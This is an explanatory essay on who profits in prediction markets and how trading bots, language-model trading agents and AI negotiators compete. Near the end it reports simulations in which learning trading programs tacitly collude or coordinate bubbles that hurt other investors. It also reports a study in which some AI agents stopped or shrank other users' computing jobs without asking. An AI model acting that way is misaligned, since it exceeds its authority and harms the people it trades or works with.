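Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so researchers can work out what each account won or lost. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) did this for 588 million trades worth $67 billion, made between November 2022 and March 2026. Among the accounts that made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits.

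Charles Martineau, one of the researchers, found that about 69% of traders lost money, according to *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, an April 2026 analysis for Bloomberg by Silverman, Popper and Patino. The data covers nearly 2.5 million accounts, so the top 1% of winners would be about 7,700 accounts. These probably belong to fewer people, because one person can own several accounts.

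The $67 billion overstates the money at stake. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers paid $24.6 billion in the same trades. The larger figure presumably counts every contract at its full $1, so a 5-cent longshot adds as much as a 95-cent favourite.

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders mostly post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. In an earlier draft, described by Edelstein (2026) in *Study*, they estimated that someone who only posts offers is nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than someone who only accepts them. The median user had never posted an offer.

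A maker can profit without any opinion about the event. Suppose a program offers 48 cents for "yes" and 49 cents for "no" on the same game. One impatient customer buys "no" at 52 cents, which fills the program's "yes" offer. Another buys "yes" at 51 cents, which fills its "no" offer. The program now holds one "yes" and one "no" contract, has paid 97 cents for the pair, and will collect $1 whoever wins. It loses money when news breaks and only its offer for the side that the news hurts is filled. Silverman and colleagues report that makers did particularly well in sport.

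### Being right and losing money

Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego, studied 222 million prediction market trades. Quantpedia's summary of the study, *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, reports that casual traders picked the right side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders did so 49.9% of the time and made $133 million.

The prices they paid explain this. Someone who buys favourites at 85 cents and wins 84% of the time loses an average of one cent per contract, while someone who buys at 45 cents and wins 47% of the time gains two. The automated accounts opened their positions more than eight days before the outcome, on average, compared with about three days for casual traders. About 70% of the automated accounts' advantage came from this timing, and the rest from not paying the spread.

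Della Vedova concludes that execution, not forecasting, decides who profits. This depends on what counts as forecasting. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract that later trades at 85 has arguably made a very good forecast of the price, if not of the event. But the result explains why casual customers can rightly feel they know their sport and still lose.

### Kalshi's election and Bloomberg's wallets

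Kalshi does not publish its customers' results, but it gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of its 2024 election markets for *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). The 0.2% of users who made more than 5,000 trades did 78.7% of the trading and gained 1.5%. People who traded only once lost 55.9%.

Most of that loss comes from Trump's win, because the one-trade users put 73% of their volume on Kamala Harris. If "Trump" cost 55 cents and "Harris" 45, that split produces a loss of 51%. Had Harris won, the same bets would have gained about 62%. So the 55.9% is a poor guide to what a one-time customer should expect to lose. The heavy traders' 1.5% is more informative, though their positions leaned towards Trump, which also helped them. Among users with more than 100 trades, four-fifths of the volume came from people who held both sides of a contract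 at some point, which looks more like earning a thin margin on a large turnover than betting on a winner.

Silverman and colleagues looked at every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025, about two million in all. More than 100,000 had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had gained that much. Nearly half had won or lost less than $10. The most active 5% of accounts did 75% of the trading, according to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*. Together they made $131 million, most of which went to 823 accounts that each gained more than $100,000. The other 95% together lost the same amount.

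Heavy traders don't usually win. Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) followed 11,989 accounts for six weeks from May 2026. The typical user spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. Among the 11% who made at least 1,000 trades, the typical account lost about $140, and 33% lost more than $1,000 while 27% gained that much. Most of the "bots" in the Bloomberg data also lost money, but a few very large winners lifted the group's total above zero.

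Unlike a bookmaker's customers, casual customers on an exchange can end up buying from someone who knows more, so their losses depend on who else is trading. Analysts at the investment bank Citizens suggested that Kalshi's users lose proportionately more than customers of sports betting apps, which Kalshi disputes. In November 2026, New York City Council investigators reported that net losses fell disproportionately on individual rather than institutional accounts, and on young rather than older users (Gouker, 2026, *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*).

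### How accurate the prices are

Prices on Polymarket are well calibrated. In the draft that Edelstein describes, events priced at 30 cents happened about 30% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents about 80%. This finding is stronger than the more famous evidence from the 2024 presidential election because it covers a large number of contracts.

Crane and Strumpf graded election forecasts by the *Brier score*, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where lower is better. On the national race, four markets without tight betting limits, including Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. One election cannot show whether the markets or the models were better calibrated. A forecaster who gave Trump 59% every day would have scored 0.168, and one who always said 50% would have scored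 0.25, but if Harris had won, the first would have scored 0.348. The markets also beat two of the models across nineteen Senate races, which is better evidence, though polling errors tend to run the same way in many states at once.

Kalshi's prices predicted 24 House races less accurately than FiveThirtyEight's model did, scoring 0.241 against 0.192 (lower is better). Those contracts opened six days before the vote and drew less than $250,000 in total. Traders correct a market's prices only when there is enough money in it to make that worth their time.

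Company earnings provide many more separate tests. Gomez-Cram reports in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that Polymarket predicted 78% of results correctly the day before companies announced them, compared with 62% for analysts. Traders bet on whether a company will beat the analysts' forecast. Large American companies do so about three quarters of the time, so always predicting "yes" might be almost as accurate as the market.

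### The 3% who move prices

Roberto Gomez-Cram and three co-authors asked whose trades make the prices accurate. Their paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. The difficulty is that, among so many accounts, thousands will have excellent records by luck. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, sets out the test they used:

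1. Take all of an account's trades and keep the events, contracts, sizes, prices and times as they were.
2. For each event, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the account's trades, turning purchases into sales and sales into purchases. All trades on one event flip together, because buying "Trump wins" and "Harris loses" is really one bet.
3. Add up the profit that this imaginary account would have made, and repeat the exercise 10,000 times.
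4. Call the account skilled if its real profit beats at least 95% of the imaginary ones.

Suppose an account bet $50 at 50 cents on each of ten events. If it was right nine times, it made $400. The chance of doing at least that well by tossing a coin is about 1%, so the test classes the account as skilled. If it was right eight times, it made $300, but the chance of matching that by tossing a coin is about 5.5%, so the test classes it as lucky.

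By this test, 54,477 accounts (3.14%) were skilled winners. Their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes, and they reacted to news first. The majority did most of the trading without making prices more accurate. Skilled winners and a small number of market makers took more than 30% of the gains. "Lucky" winners, 29% of accounts, took the other 69%, and the remaining two-thirds of accounts bore all the losses.

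A large share of Polymarket's concentrated profits may therefore be luck. But "lucky" here only means that the test could not prove skill, and a good trader with a short record would land in that group. Some of the 54,477 are presumably lucky too, since a 95% threshold lets through up to one unskilled account in 20. Better evidence of skill comes from a test in which the researchers set aside a random part of the events. Of the accounts that looked skilled on the other events, 44% also looked skilled on the ones set aside. Luck alone would give about 5%, and studies of mutual fund managers find roughly 10%. The events were selected at random rather than from a later period, so this doesn't show that one year's winners keep winning the next year. Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence from month to month, and they think selection might explain even that.

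The test also does not show how the skilled accounts get their information, which could come from injury reports or stolen secrets. It leaves out anyone who traded on fewer than ten events, which includes most one-time insiders. In April 2026 American prosecutors charged an army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 in 13 Polymarket trades. Mitts and Ofir used a statistical screen to estimate suspicious profits across the platform at about $143 million. Akey and colleagues studied the most successful accounts in detail and think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

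### Is a crowd of 54,000 still a crowd?

Gomez-Cram presents the finding as a challenge to the "wisdom of crowds". One reply is that 54,000 accounts are a large crowd compared with the thousand or so people in an opinion poll. The study also pools all subjects together, and the accounts that do well in basketball probably know nothing special about elections. Nobody has shown that a committee of twenty experts would price 98,906 events as well.

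In any single market, though, the crowd is much smaller. Dubach's *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* measured how offers were spread among accounts in 600 Polymarket markets. The median market was about as concentrated as if 32 equally active accounts had posted every offer. The accounts posting offers aren't necessarily Gomez-Cram's skilled winners, but the finding suggests that the price of a typical contract depends on dozens of participants.

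The result counts against the idea that a price is accurate because it averages everyone's opinion. Crane and Strumpf found the same thing using a different method. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. Casual traders tended to back the party that was popular where they lived, but this link disappeared among users with more than 100 trades. The exchange PredictIt limits how much such frequent traders can bet by capping each person at $850 per contract. Its prices on the 2024 race scored 0.219, worse than the other markets but better than the models.

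The losers still matter to accuracy, because their losses pay for the research, as in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

### What counts as a bot

The blockchain identifies accounts but doesn't show whether a person or a program controls them. The widely repeated claim that bots take Polymarket's profits goes back to a rule that Della Vedova devised and Bloomberg adopted. The rule counts an account as a bot if it averages at least 50 trades a day on the days it trades, or if it has made 1,000 trades in total.

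Over the 16 months that Bloomberg covered, 1,000 trades is about two a day. A keen sports fan could do that by hand, and one large order can count as several trades if it fills against several offers. The rule also counts a program that trades twice a week as human. But the typical account that met the rule made 89 trades per active day, which few people would do manually. The label is probably right for most of the trading and wrong for some of the accounts.

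*880 Bots, 9,702 Humans*, by 0xinsider, a company that tracks Polymarket accounts, uses a stricter rule. It counts an account as a bot only if the account combines high frequency, regular timing, precision and scale, and it classes doubtful cases as human. By this rule, about 8% of 10,582 active traders were bots. Neither method can show whether a bot uses a trained model or a language model, because a ten-line script that reposts the same offer would count as a bot under both.

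### Profits that need no forecast

Some of the money goes to arbitrageurs, who exploit inconsistent prices and don't have to predict outcomes. Saguillo and colleagues estimated that arbitrageurs made about $40 million on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025.

In the simplest kind of arbitrage, a trader buys both sides of one question. If "yes" costs 55 cents and "no" costs 42, the trader pays 97 cents for a certain $1. The other kind involves two logically linked questions. Suppose "Team A wins" costs 50 cents, while "Team A wins by at least two goals" costs 55. The second shouldn't cost more than the first, since a team can't win by two goals without winning. A trader can buy "yes" on the first for 50 cents and "no" on the second for 45. Together they cost 95 cents and pay $2 if the team wins by exactly one goal, and $1 otherwise. The main danger is that the price moves between the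 two purchases.

Software finds the first kind by adding up prices. Finding the second kind requires noticing that two differently worded questions are connected. Saguillo and colleagues used language models to find such pairs. Traders could do the same, though the study doesn't show that any did.

Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground* cites the $40 million as evidence for another strategy, in which a bot buys 15-minute bitcoin contracts when Polymarket's price lags behind the crypto exchanges. The $40 million doesn't measure profits from that strategy, which is the same race to trade at outdated prices that happens in the stock market.

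Traders have also made money by influencing the outcome they bet on. In February 2026 Polymarket launched a contract on whether bitcoin would rise over the next five minutes. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that large orders then began to hit the crypto exchange Binance in the last ten seconds of each period, after which the price move partly reversed. In the periods with the most lopsided late orders, a side with a 90–100% chance of winning just before the end lost 34% of the time when the orders went against it, compared with 1% in normal periods. The paper identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the periods with the most lopsided orders. Retail traders lost $7.6 million.

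In August Polymarket began to settle the contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds. A group of accounts that the researchers had picked by the same rule made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked the accounts for having won. But the burst of late orders also largely disappeared, so the new settlement method seems to have worked without the limits that bookmakers place on winners.

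### Language models with real money

Arcada Labs gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and let them trade on Polymarket as well from 9 February. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Prediction Arena*:

| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return, 57 days | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return, 4 weeks |
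|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0% |

Trading costs could account for much of the models' losses on Kalshi. The models always bought immediately from whoever was offering, which made them takers, and most people lose money as takers. On a 50-cent contract, Kalshi's fee is 1.75 cents, and half of a 3-cent spread adds 1.5 cents. A model with no edge would therefore lose about 6.5% of every stake, and about a quarter of its money after staking its whole account four times. Bad forecasts caused the rest of the losses. Grok 4.1 Fast lost the most despite trading the least, and in the first month it won only 15.4% of the bets it held to the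 end.

The Polymarket losses look much smaller, but the models traded less there and for half as long. They lost roughly another 10% of their starting money on Kalshi over the last 23 days. They could choose from all the markets on Polymarket but had a fixed list of 29 series on Kalshi. Being able to decline a bet may have helped, but Zhang and colleagues can't separate that effect from a difference in prices.

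All six models are now out of date. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer ones, including GPT-5.4, which gained 1.2% on Kalshi, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gained 6% on Polymarket. Those tests lasted three days and used simulated money, so they provide almost no evidence.

The largest recent record of language models trading real money comes from crypto. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two fleets of agents that their own company ran between February and August. One consisted of 3,505 customer-funded accounts that traded joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks. The other traded *perpetuals*, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. Neither fleet showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The agents trading perpetuals typically took positions worth five times their own money,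 whether the market was calm or volatile. When the researchers replayed 416 of the situations with several leading models, they could not tell which models made better decisions.

There seems to be no comparable public record of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or other models from the second half of 2026 trading event contracts with real money, though a firm with a profitable record may be keeping it private.

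## When the opponents are also machines: competition, collusion and arms races

Most of the machines described so far won money from people who were slower or less well informed. Once every serious competitor has a similar machine, none has that advantage over the others, but they may all still profit at their customers' expense.

Suppose two firms make a market in a small company's shares, and customers pay $100 a day more in spreads than it costs to serve them. If the firms compete on price, each narrows its spread to win the other's business, and the customers end up keeping the $100. If an exchange rule stops the firms from narrowing the spread, they may compete by buying faster lines and better models, and the $100 goes to the companies that sell them. The two firms can also keep the $100 themselves if both hold back from competing, which they can do without an agreement.

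Customers got some of the gains when the New York Stock Exchange automated its quotes in 2003. The speed races measured on the London Stock Exchange are an arms race. Evidence that trading machines collude comes mainly from simulations.

### What an arms race costs

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such a race in 1980. Several rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses how much to spend, and its share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. (The share can also stand for a chance of winning the whole prize.) A rival that spends x while the others together spend S earns

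**profit = V × x ÷ (x + S) − x**

One more dollar of spending raises this rival's winnings by V × S ÷ (x + S)² dollars, so it pays to keep spending until that amount falls to one dollar. If all n rivals are alike, S is (n − 1)x and the total is nx. The condition becomes V(n − 1) ÷ (n²x) = 1, which gives

**each rival spends V(n − 1) ÷ n², and together they spend V(n − 1) ÷ n**

For a prize of $100:

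| Rivals | Each spends | All spend | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| 3 | $22.22 | $66.67 | $11.11 |
| 5 | $16 | $80 | $4 |
| 10 | $9 | $90 | $1 |

Ten rivals use up $90 of the $100, although none of them spends more than $9.

In this model, a rival that spends slightly more gets only a slightly larger share. If the biggest spender instead takes everything, even two equal rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average. Unequal rivals spend less, because the weaker one has little hope of winning. That may be why the two firms that dominated the auctions for a cryptocurrency fast lane paid only a quarter to a half of what they made.

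If AI makes every dollar of spending twice as effective for everybody, a rival's share becomes 2x ÷ (2x + 2S), which is the same as x ÷ (x + S). Nobody's share changes, and nobody has a reason to spend less than before.

Each rival still has a good reason to buy the better AI. When two rivals compete for a $100 prize, each keeps $25 after its spending. If only one upgrades, both spend $22.22, but the upgraded rival takes two-thirds of the prize and keeps $44.44, while the other keeps $11.11. If the upgrade costs $10, the first buyer is $9.44 better off after paying for it. The second rival is then better off buying too, because it keeps $15 rather than $11.11. Both end up with $15, compared with the $25 each would have kept if the upgrade had not been available.

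### When upgrading stops paying

Not counting its cost, the upgrade was worth $19.44 to the first buyer and $13.89 to the second. How quickly the benefit falls as others adopt the upgrade depends on what happens to those who don't.

Investors who haven't upgraded their forecasting model have some protection in a market with a public price. This is partly why Shimao's simulated investors valued a better model 44% less once the others in their group had it. Investors who haven't upgraded can also do nothing and wait.

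A poker player has no such price to learn from. At the six-player table where each casual player loses 2.5 big blinds per hundred hands to each professional, a casual player facing one professional and four other casual players loses 2.5. By learning to play as well as the professional, that player would instead win 2.5 from each of the four, or 10 in total, a gain of 12.5. A casual player facing five professionals loses 12.5, and learning to play as well as they do would bring that loss to zero, which is also a gain of 12.5. Studying is therefore worth the same to someone who will keep playing, however many opponents have already studied.

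The calculation changes if that player can leave the table. With four or more professionals seated, even they make no profit after the house fee, so quitting is at least as good as studying. Arms races are therefore worst where people can't leave. A hobby player can quit, but a market-making firm with expensive staff and equipment will probably keep upgrading for some time after returns become poor.

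### Why two rivals might hold back

In the earlier example of funds sharing one forecast, two funds each bought $3 million of an underpriced share and made $9,000 apiece. They would have made more if both had bought less:

| | Fund A buys | Fund B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $3 million | $3 million | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Both hold back | $2.25 million | $2.25 million | $10,125 | $10,125 |
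| Only B holds back | $3.375 million | $2.25 million | $11,391 | $7,594 |

Each fund earns an eighth more when both hold back than when they compete, but each is tempted to cheat. Cheating pushes the price higher than it would go if both held back. If the funds meet repeatedly, B can respond to a suspicious price by competing hard for the next two rounds. A then gains $1,266 once from cheating and loses $1,125 in each of those rounds. Economists call B's response a *price-trigger strategy*.

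When both funds hold back, the price of a share worth $101 stops at $100.45 instead of $100.60. The people selling to the funds get less, and the price reflects less of what the funds know.

It would be illegal for two fund managers to agree to this. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) examines whether trading programs can arrive at it on their own.

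### How the programs learn

In the simulation, two programs trade the same asset in every round, and each knows what the asset is worth. They cannot communicate or see each other's orders. The other participants are traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore the news and trade on whether the price looks high or low, and a market maker who sets the price.

Each program uses *Q-learning*, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry for every combination of a situation and an order size. The situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's true value and the current true value. Each entry is an estimate of long-run profit, and after a round the program updates the one it has just used:

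**new estimate = 99% of the old one + 1% of (this round's profit + 95% of the best estimate for the next situation)**

At first the programs choose order sizes almost at random, but they gradually shift to picking the size with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and stopped a run only when both programs had kept the same strategy for a million rounds in a row.

When random trading is light, the programs come to hold back in stages:

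1. While both choose at random, large orders look best, because a program that trades heavily on good news does well against an opponent that often doesn't.
2. As the experimenting fades, both programs place large orders. They push the price against each other, profits fall, and the estimates for large orders sink.
3. Eventually small orders have the higher estimate in situations where the last price moved only moderately. Both programs then place small orders, which keeps the price moderate and brings the same situation back, and the estimates for small orders climb.
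4. After a strong price move, large orders still have the higher estimate, so both programs trade heavily for a round or two.

The fourth step works as a punishment, though neither program has any concept of one.

The programs ended up about three-quarters of the way from full competition to a perfect cartel. That raised their profits by only about 10%, which fits the example above, where a perfect cartel of two gains 12.5%.

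Three further tests support the idea that punishment sustains the arrangement. When Dou and colleagues disturbed the price by a tiny amount, nothing happened. When they disturbed it by more, both programs traded heavily in the next round, and by about the same amount whether the disturbance was moderate or very large. When they forced one program to cheat for a round, it made extra money in that round, but both programs lost money in the next. When they stopped the programs from observing the last price, the extra profit disappeared.

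### Holding back by mistake

When random trading is heavy, a program can infer little from the last price about what the other program did, so punishment cannot work. The programs held back anyway, more because of bad luck than strategy.

Suppose a program's estimate for a large order is 200 and its estimate for a small one is 195. A burst of random buying then causes a loss of 1,000 on one large order. By the formula above, the estimate for large orders drops to about 190. This is below the estimate for small orders, so the program stops placing large ones and the estimate stays too low. A lucky gain of 1,000 would have raised the estimate to about 210, but the program would have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. The programs therefore tend to stop placing large orders, because these are more exposed to luck and only bad luck has a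 lasting effect on the estimates.

Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others. In one setting with little noise, each program made about 54 units per round, all of it from the investors who ignored the news. Based on the 10% figure, only about 5 of the 54 came from holding back, and informed traders would have won the rest anyway.

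Dou and colleagues warn that if regulators limited how much a trading program can remember, they could prevent the punishment strategy but make the second problem worse. More competitors help in both settings. As the number of programs rose from two to nine, prices became more accurate and the extra profit shrank, though when random trading was light it shrank only from four programs upwards.

Market makers' programs show a similar pattern. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had Q-learning programs compete to quote prices to customers, some of whom might know more than the programs did. The programs learned to protect themselves against adverse selection, but they also charged more than the competitive price, and the excess was larger when their feedback was noisier. The programs do not condition their quotes on past prices, so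 they cannot punish a rival that undercuts them. In an earlier version of the paper, the excess shrank as the number of market makers rose.

### Would real firms behave like this?

The simulated programs learn very slowly, taking between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round per second during the New York Stock Exchange's six and a half trading hours a day, the fastest run would take more than three years and the slowest about 8,500. Markets change much faster than that. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train their programs in simulated markets before using them, which is true. But a firm's simulator relies on the firm's guess about how its rivals behave, while in the study the rivals learned together from the start.

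Real firms also employ people who look for missed opportunities, so an arrangement that rests on a learning error should be fragile. In the heavy-noise setting, a program that was forced to trade more aggressively earned more that round, and its rival did not respond. A single firm that noticed this could keep profiting from it indefinitely. The punishment strategy is sturdier because cheating loses money. But it needs few competitors and little random trading, and the simulated markets in which it worked also had many investors who ignored the news.

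Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues state that there was none. The distinction matters legally because competition law mostly looks for communication or shared intent, and these programs leave evidence of neither. But investors trading against the programs get worse prices whatever the behavior is called.

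Nobody has yet shown algorithmic collusion in live trading. Goldstein (2026), Dou's co-author, told the European Central Bank's annual forum that data limitations mean it can't readily be tested empirically. His presentation also cited early theoretical work suggesting that humans may still have an advantage over trading algorithms in many cases. Taking Colliard's and Dou's results together, I think algorithmic collusion is plausible in quiet markets with two or three dominant firms and unlikely in crowded ones.

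Newer simulations use programs that can plan several steps ahead. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) places such programs in a market where some investors buy because prices have been rising. The programs learned, again without communicating, to buy together until a bubble formed and then sell together to the investors who had followed them. This does more damage than holding back, because the strategy works by moving the price away from the asset's value.

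### Markets made up of language models

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge, whereas Q-learning programs start with none. In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 small prediction markets to test whether language models could use this knowledge to work out what other traders know. Each market had three language models as its only traders, and an automatic market maker traded with all of them. Each model had £1,000 and part of the answer, and the three parts together settled the question.

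In the easiest version, a contract pays £1 if a company meets its sales target in at least two of three countries, and each trader knows the result for one. All three targets have been met. The first trader knows of one success, works out a 75% chance that the contract will pay and moves the price to 75p. The second trader infers from that price that the first knows of a success. It knows of another, so it moves the price to £1.

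In the hardest version, the contract pays only if the company met *exactly* two targets. Trader 1 knows the results for countries B and C, trader 2 for A and C, and trader 3 for A and B. Again the company has met all three, so the contract is worthless.

1. Trader 1 sees that B and C succeeded. The contract pays if A failed and not otherwise, so the price should be 50p. Everyone can now rule out that B and C both failed, because trader 1 would then have priced the contract at zero.
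2. Trader 2 sees that A and C succeeded, also gets 50p, and leaves the price alone.
3. Trader 3 sees that A and B succeeded. If C had failed, trader 2 would have known that A succeeded and, from step 1, that B must have too. Trader 2 would then have moved the price to £1. Since trader 2 didn't, C succeeded, and trader 3 should sell until the price is zero.

The next table gives the share of markets whose final price came within 10p of the right answer, for the four strongest January teams and for teams of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that Galanis tested in April.

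| The contract pays if the company met | Strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| At least two targets (it met three) | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| All three (it met two) | 86.8% | 100% |
| All three (it did) | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Exactly two, with each trader knowing two results | 22.2% | 16.7% |

Across the January markets, the median price of the correct answer was close to £1 in the first two versions, about 75p in the third and 50p in the last, no better than a coin toss. The stronger April models were badly wrong less often in the hardest version, but mostly because two-thirds of their markets stayed near 50p.

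The puzzle is a disguised version of a famous one about guessing the colour of your own hat. When asked separately, each January model could describe the original fairly accurately, but none appears to have recognised it in the market. People do badly on such problems too, and rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know. Models released since April may do better, so I would treat the ceiling as a finding about early 2026. The more durable finding is that capable traders can collectively know the answer while the market price fails to reflect it.

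Letting the models post comments did not help. Their private notes averaged 84 words and their public messages about 40, and they often kept their information to themselves. They shared the most in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible last rounds in different versions of the game, even when they knew that the game would run to round 9. Traders who planned ahead would have shared their information at their own last turn, when doing so could no longer hurt them, but most of the models did not. Models like these would probably have had trouble sustaining a price-trigger strategy.

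Galanis also estimated how an arms race affects profits. Each extra point on a general index of model capability raised a trader's profit by £14.08, and each extra point in the three traders' average score lowered it by £11.02. If one trader upgrades by ten points, a little less than the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini, its profit rises by about £104 and each rival's falls by £37. If all three upgrade, each gains only £31. That £31 comes from the market maker, which pays out more when the final price is closer to the truth. An ordinary exchange has no such sponsor, so the gain from a general upgrade would have to come from somebody else. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 12 teams.

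### Bubbles

Accurate prices also require traders to stop buying when a price is too high. *Dissecting AI Trading* tested whether language models do this by having 20 copies of one model, or 12 copies of each of two models, trade a single stock for 20 rounds. Each share paid an average of 0.70 per round, and cash earned 5% interest. Since 14 units of cash also earn 0.70 per round, a share was worth 14 throughout. The agents had all the information they needed to work this out.

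Bubbles still formed in some of the markets. The agents wrote down their plans before each round, and during bubbles they described buying because the price was rising and holding for a while before selling. Prompts that discouraged this made the bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged it made them larger. A brokerage could make its customers' agents more cautious with a few lines of text, but a careless or dishonest one could just as easily make them less cautious.

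Results from other experiments vary on how common such bubbles are. According to Galanis's summary, Henning and colleagues found in 2025 that language models kept prices close to the share's value in a classic experiment where human traders reliably produce bubbles. Saxena and colleagues (2026) saw outcomes ranging from accurate prices to speculation, and found that advanced models adapted to weaker ones and profited from them.

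Copies of the same model also tend to do the same thing at the same time. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had nine agents choose between two services with limited room. To finish all eight possible jobs, at least six agents had to pick the first service and at least two the second. The group did markedly worse when every agent received the same random number as a guide than when each received a different one, although the overall share of choices going to each service was about the same in both cases. Traders who all run one popular model could similarly crowd into a trade, and some deliberate variety would help.

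### Agents that bargain for people

Two people negotiating through AI agents also divide a fixed sum, at least when only the price is open. Suppose a seller would take $8,000 for a used car and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, leaving $2,000 to share. Equally good agents might split it evenly. If a better agent gets 60% against a weaker one, a buyer gains $200 by upgrading, whether to get ahead of the seller or to catch up. As in poker, the benefit doesn't fall as more people upgrade. Once both sides have upgraded, they are back to an even split, but both have paid for the upgrade.

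In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate consumer purchases for both buyer and seller. Different models got significantly different deals for their users, and some made mistakes such as overspending or accepting unreasonable terms. If better models cost more, richer customers will tend to get better prices.

Most dealings between agents involve more than a price, and then a poor negotiation can shrink the total. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave groups of users something to share, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In one arrangement a single coordinator served everybody. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. Separate agents did worse in all four environments. The table covers three of them:

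| What the users shared | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget (% of best possible value) | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for merging code (% of best possible value) | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar, patient's facts spread over several calls (% of urgent cases handled) | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

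In the fourth, a shared food order or booking, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

Greed explains only part of this. In the computing task, many agents did nothing. As groups grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same task without it, because an agent was setting priorities.

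In the shared bookings, the agents failed mostly because they had not read their messages. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in at least 94% of cases, but had it in view when ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases and blocked checkout while messages were unread. With that block, Opus 5 honoured 73% of the requests, against 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, three firmer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

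These repairs are easy to make, so the losses may shrink quickly as companies learn to build such systems. But someone needs the authority to make them. A clinic can write rules for every agent that uses its calendar, and a laboratory can appoint a lead agent to set priorities, which also worked well in the tests. Only an exchange or a regulator has such authority over rival firms. If the firms appointed a lead agent to decide how much each should trade, they would be forming a cartel.

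## How far the lessons carry to jobs across the economy

A trading firm's gain is mostly another trader's loss, but most people earn a living by making or doing something that other people want. If a bricklayer finds a faster way to build walls, customers get more walls, and other bricklayers can copy the method without making it useless. The lessons from poker, trading and betting apply more to a job the more closely it resembles a contest.

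### Four features of the three contests

Machines hurt human winners in poker, trading and betting partly because the total to be won is nearly fixed. By contrast, when every bakery gets a better oven, the same staff bake more bread and customers pay less for it. Bakers can all gain from this, unlike poker players, but they can also lose if people don't want much more bread, so growth in total output doesn't protect every worker.

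A professional gambler's income depends on skill relative to competitors. Six excellent nurses on one ward, by contrast, all earn a wage because the patients need them. Some ordinary pay also depends on rank, as when salespeople compete for bonuses or applicants compete for a single vacancy.

Contests also give quick and exact scores. A poker program can play hundreds of millions of hands against itself and count the chips after each one. Nobody can practise teaching that way, because a teacher's effect on a child may take years to appear and no single number captures it. Programming is closer to poker, since a computer can often test code within seconds.

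Finally, a winning method is easy to copy in a game like poker, where another copy of a strong program costs almost nothing. But a hospital that automates its billing has to connect the software to its records, train its staff and decide who answers for mistakes. Language models have made copying easier everywhere, because thousands of companies can rent the same model on the same day.

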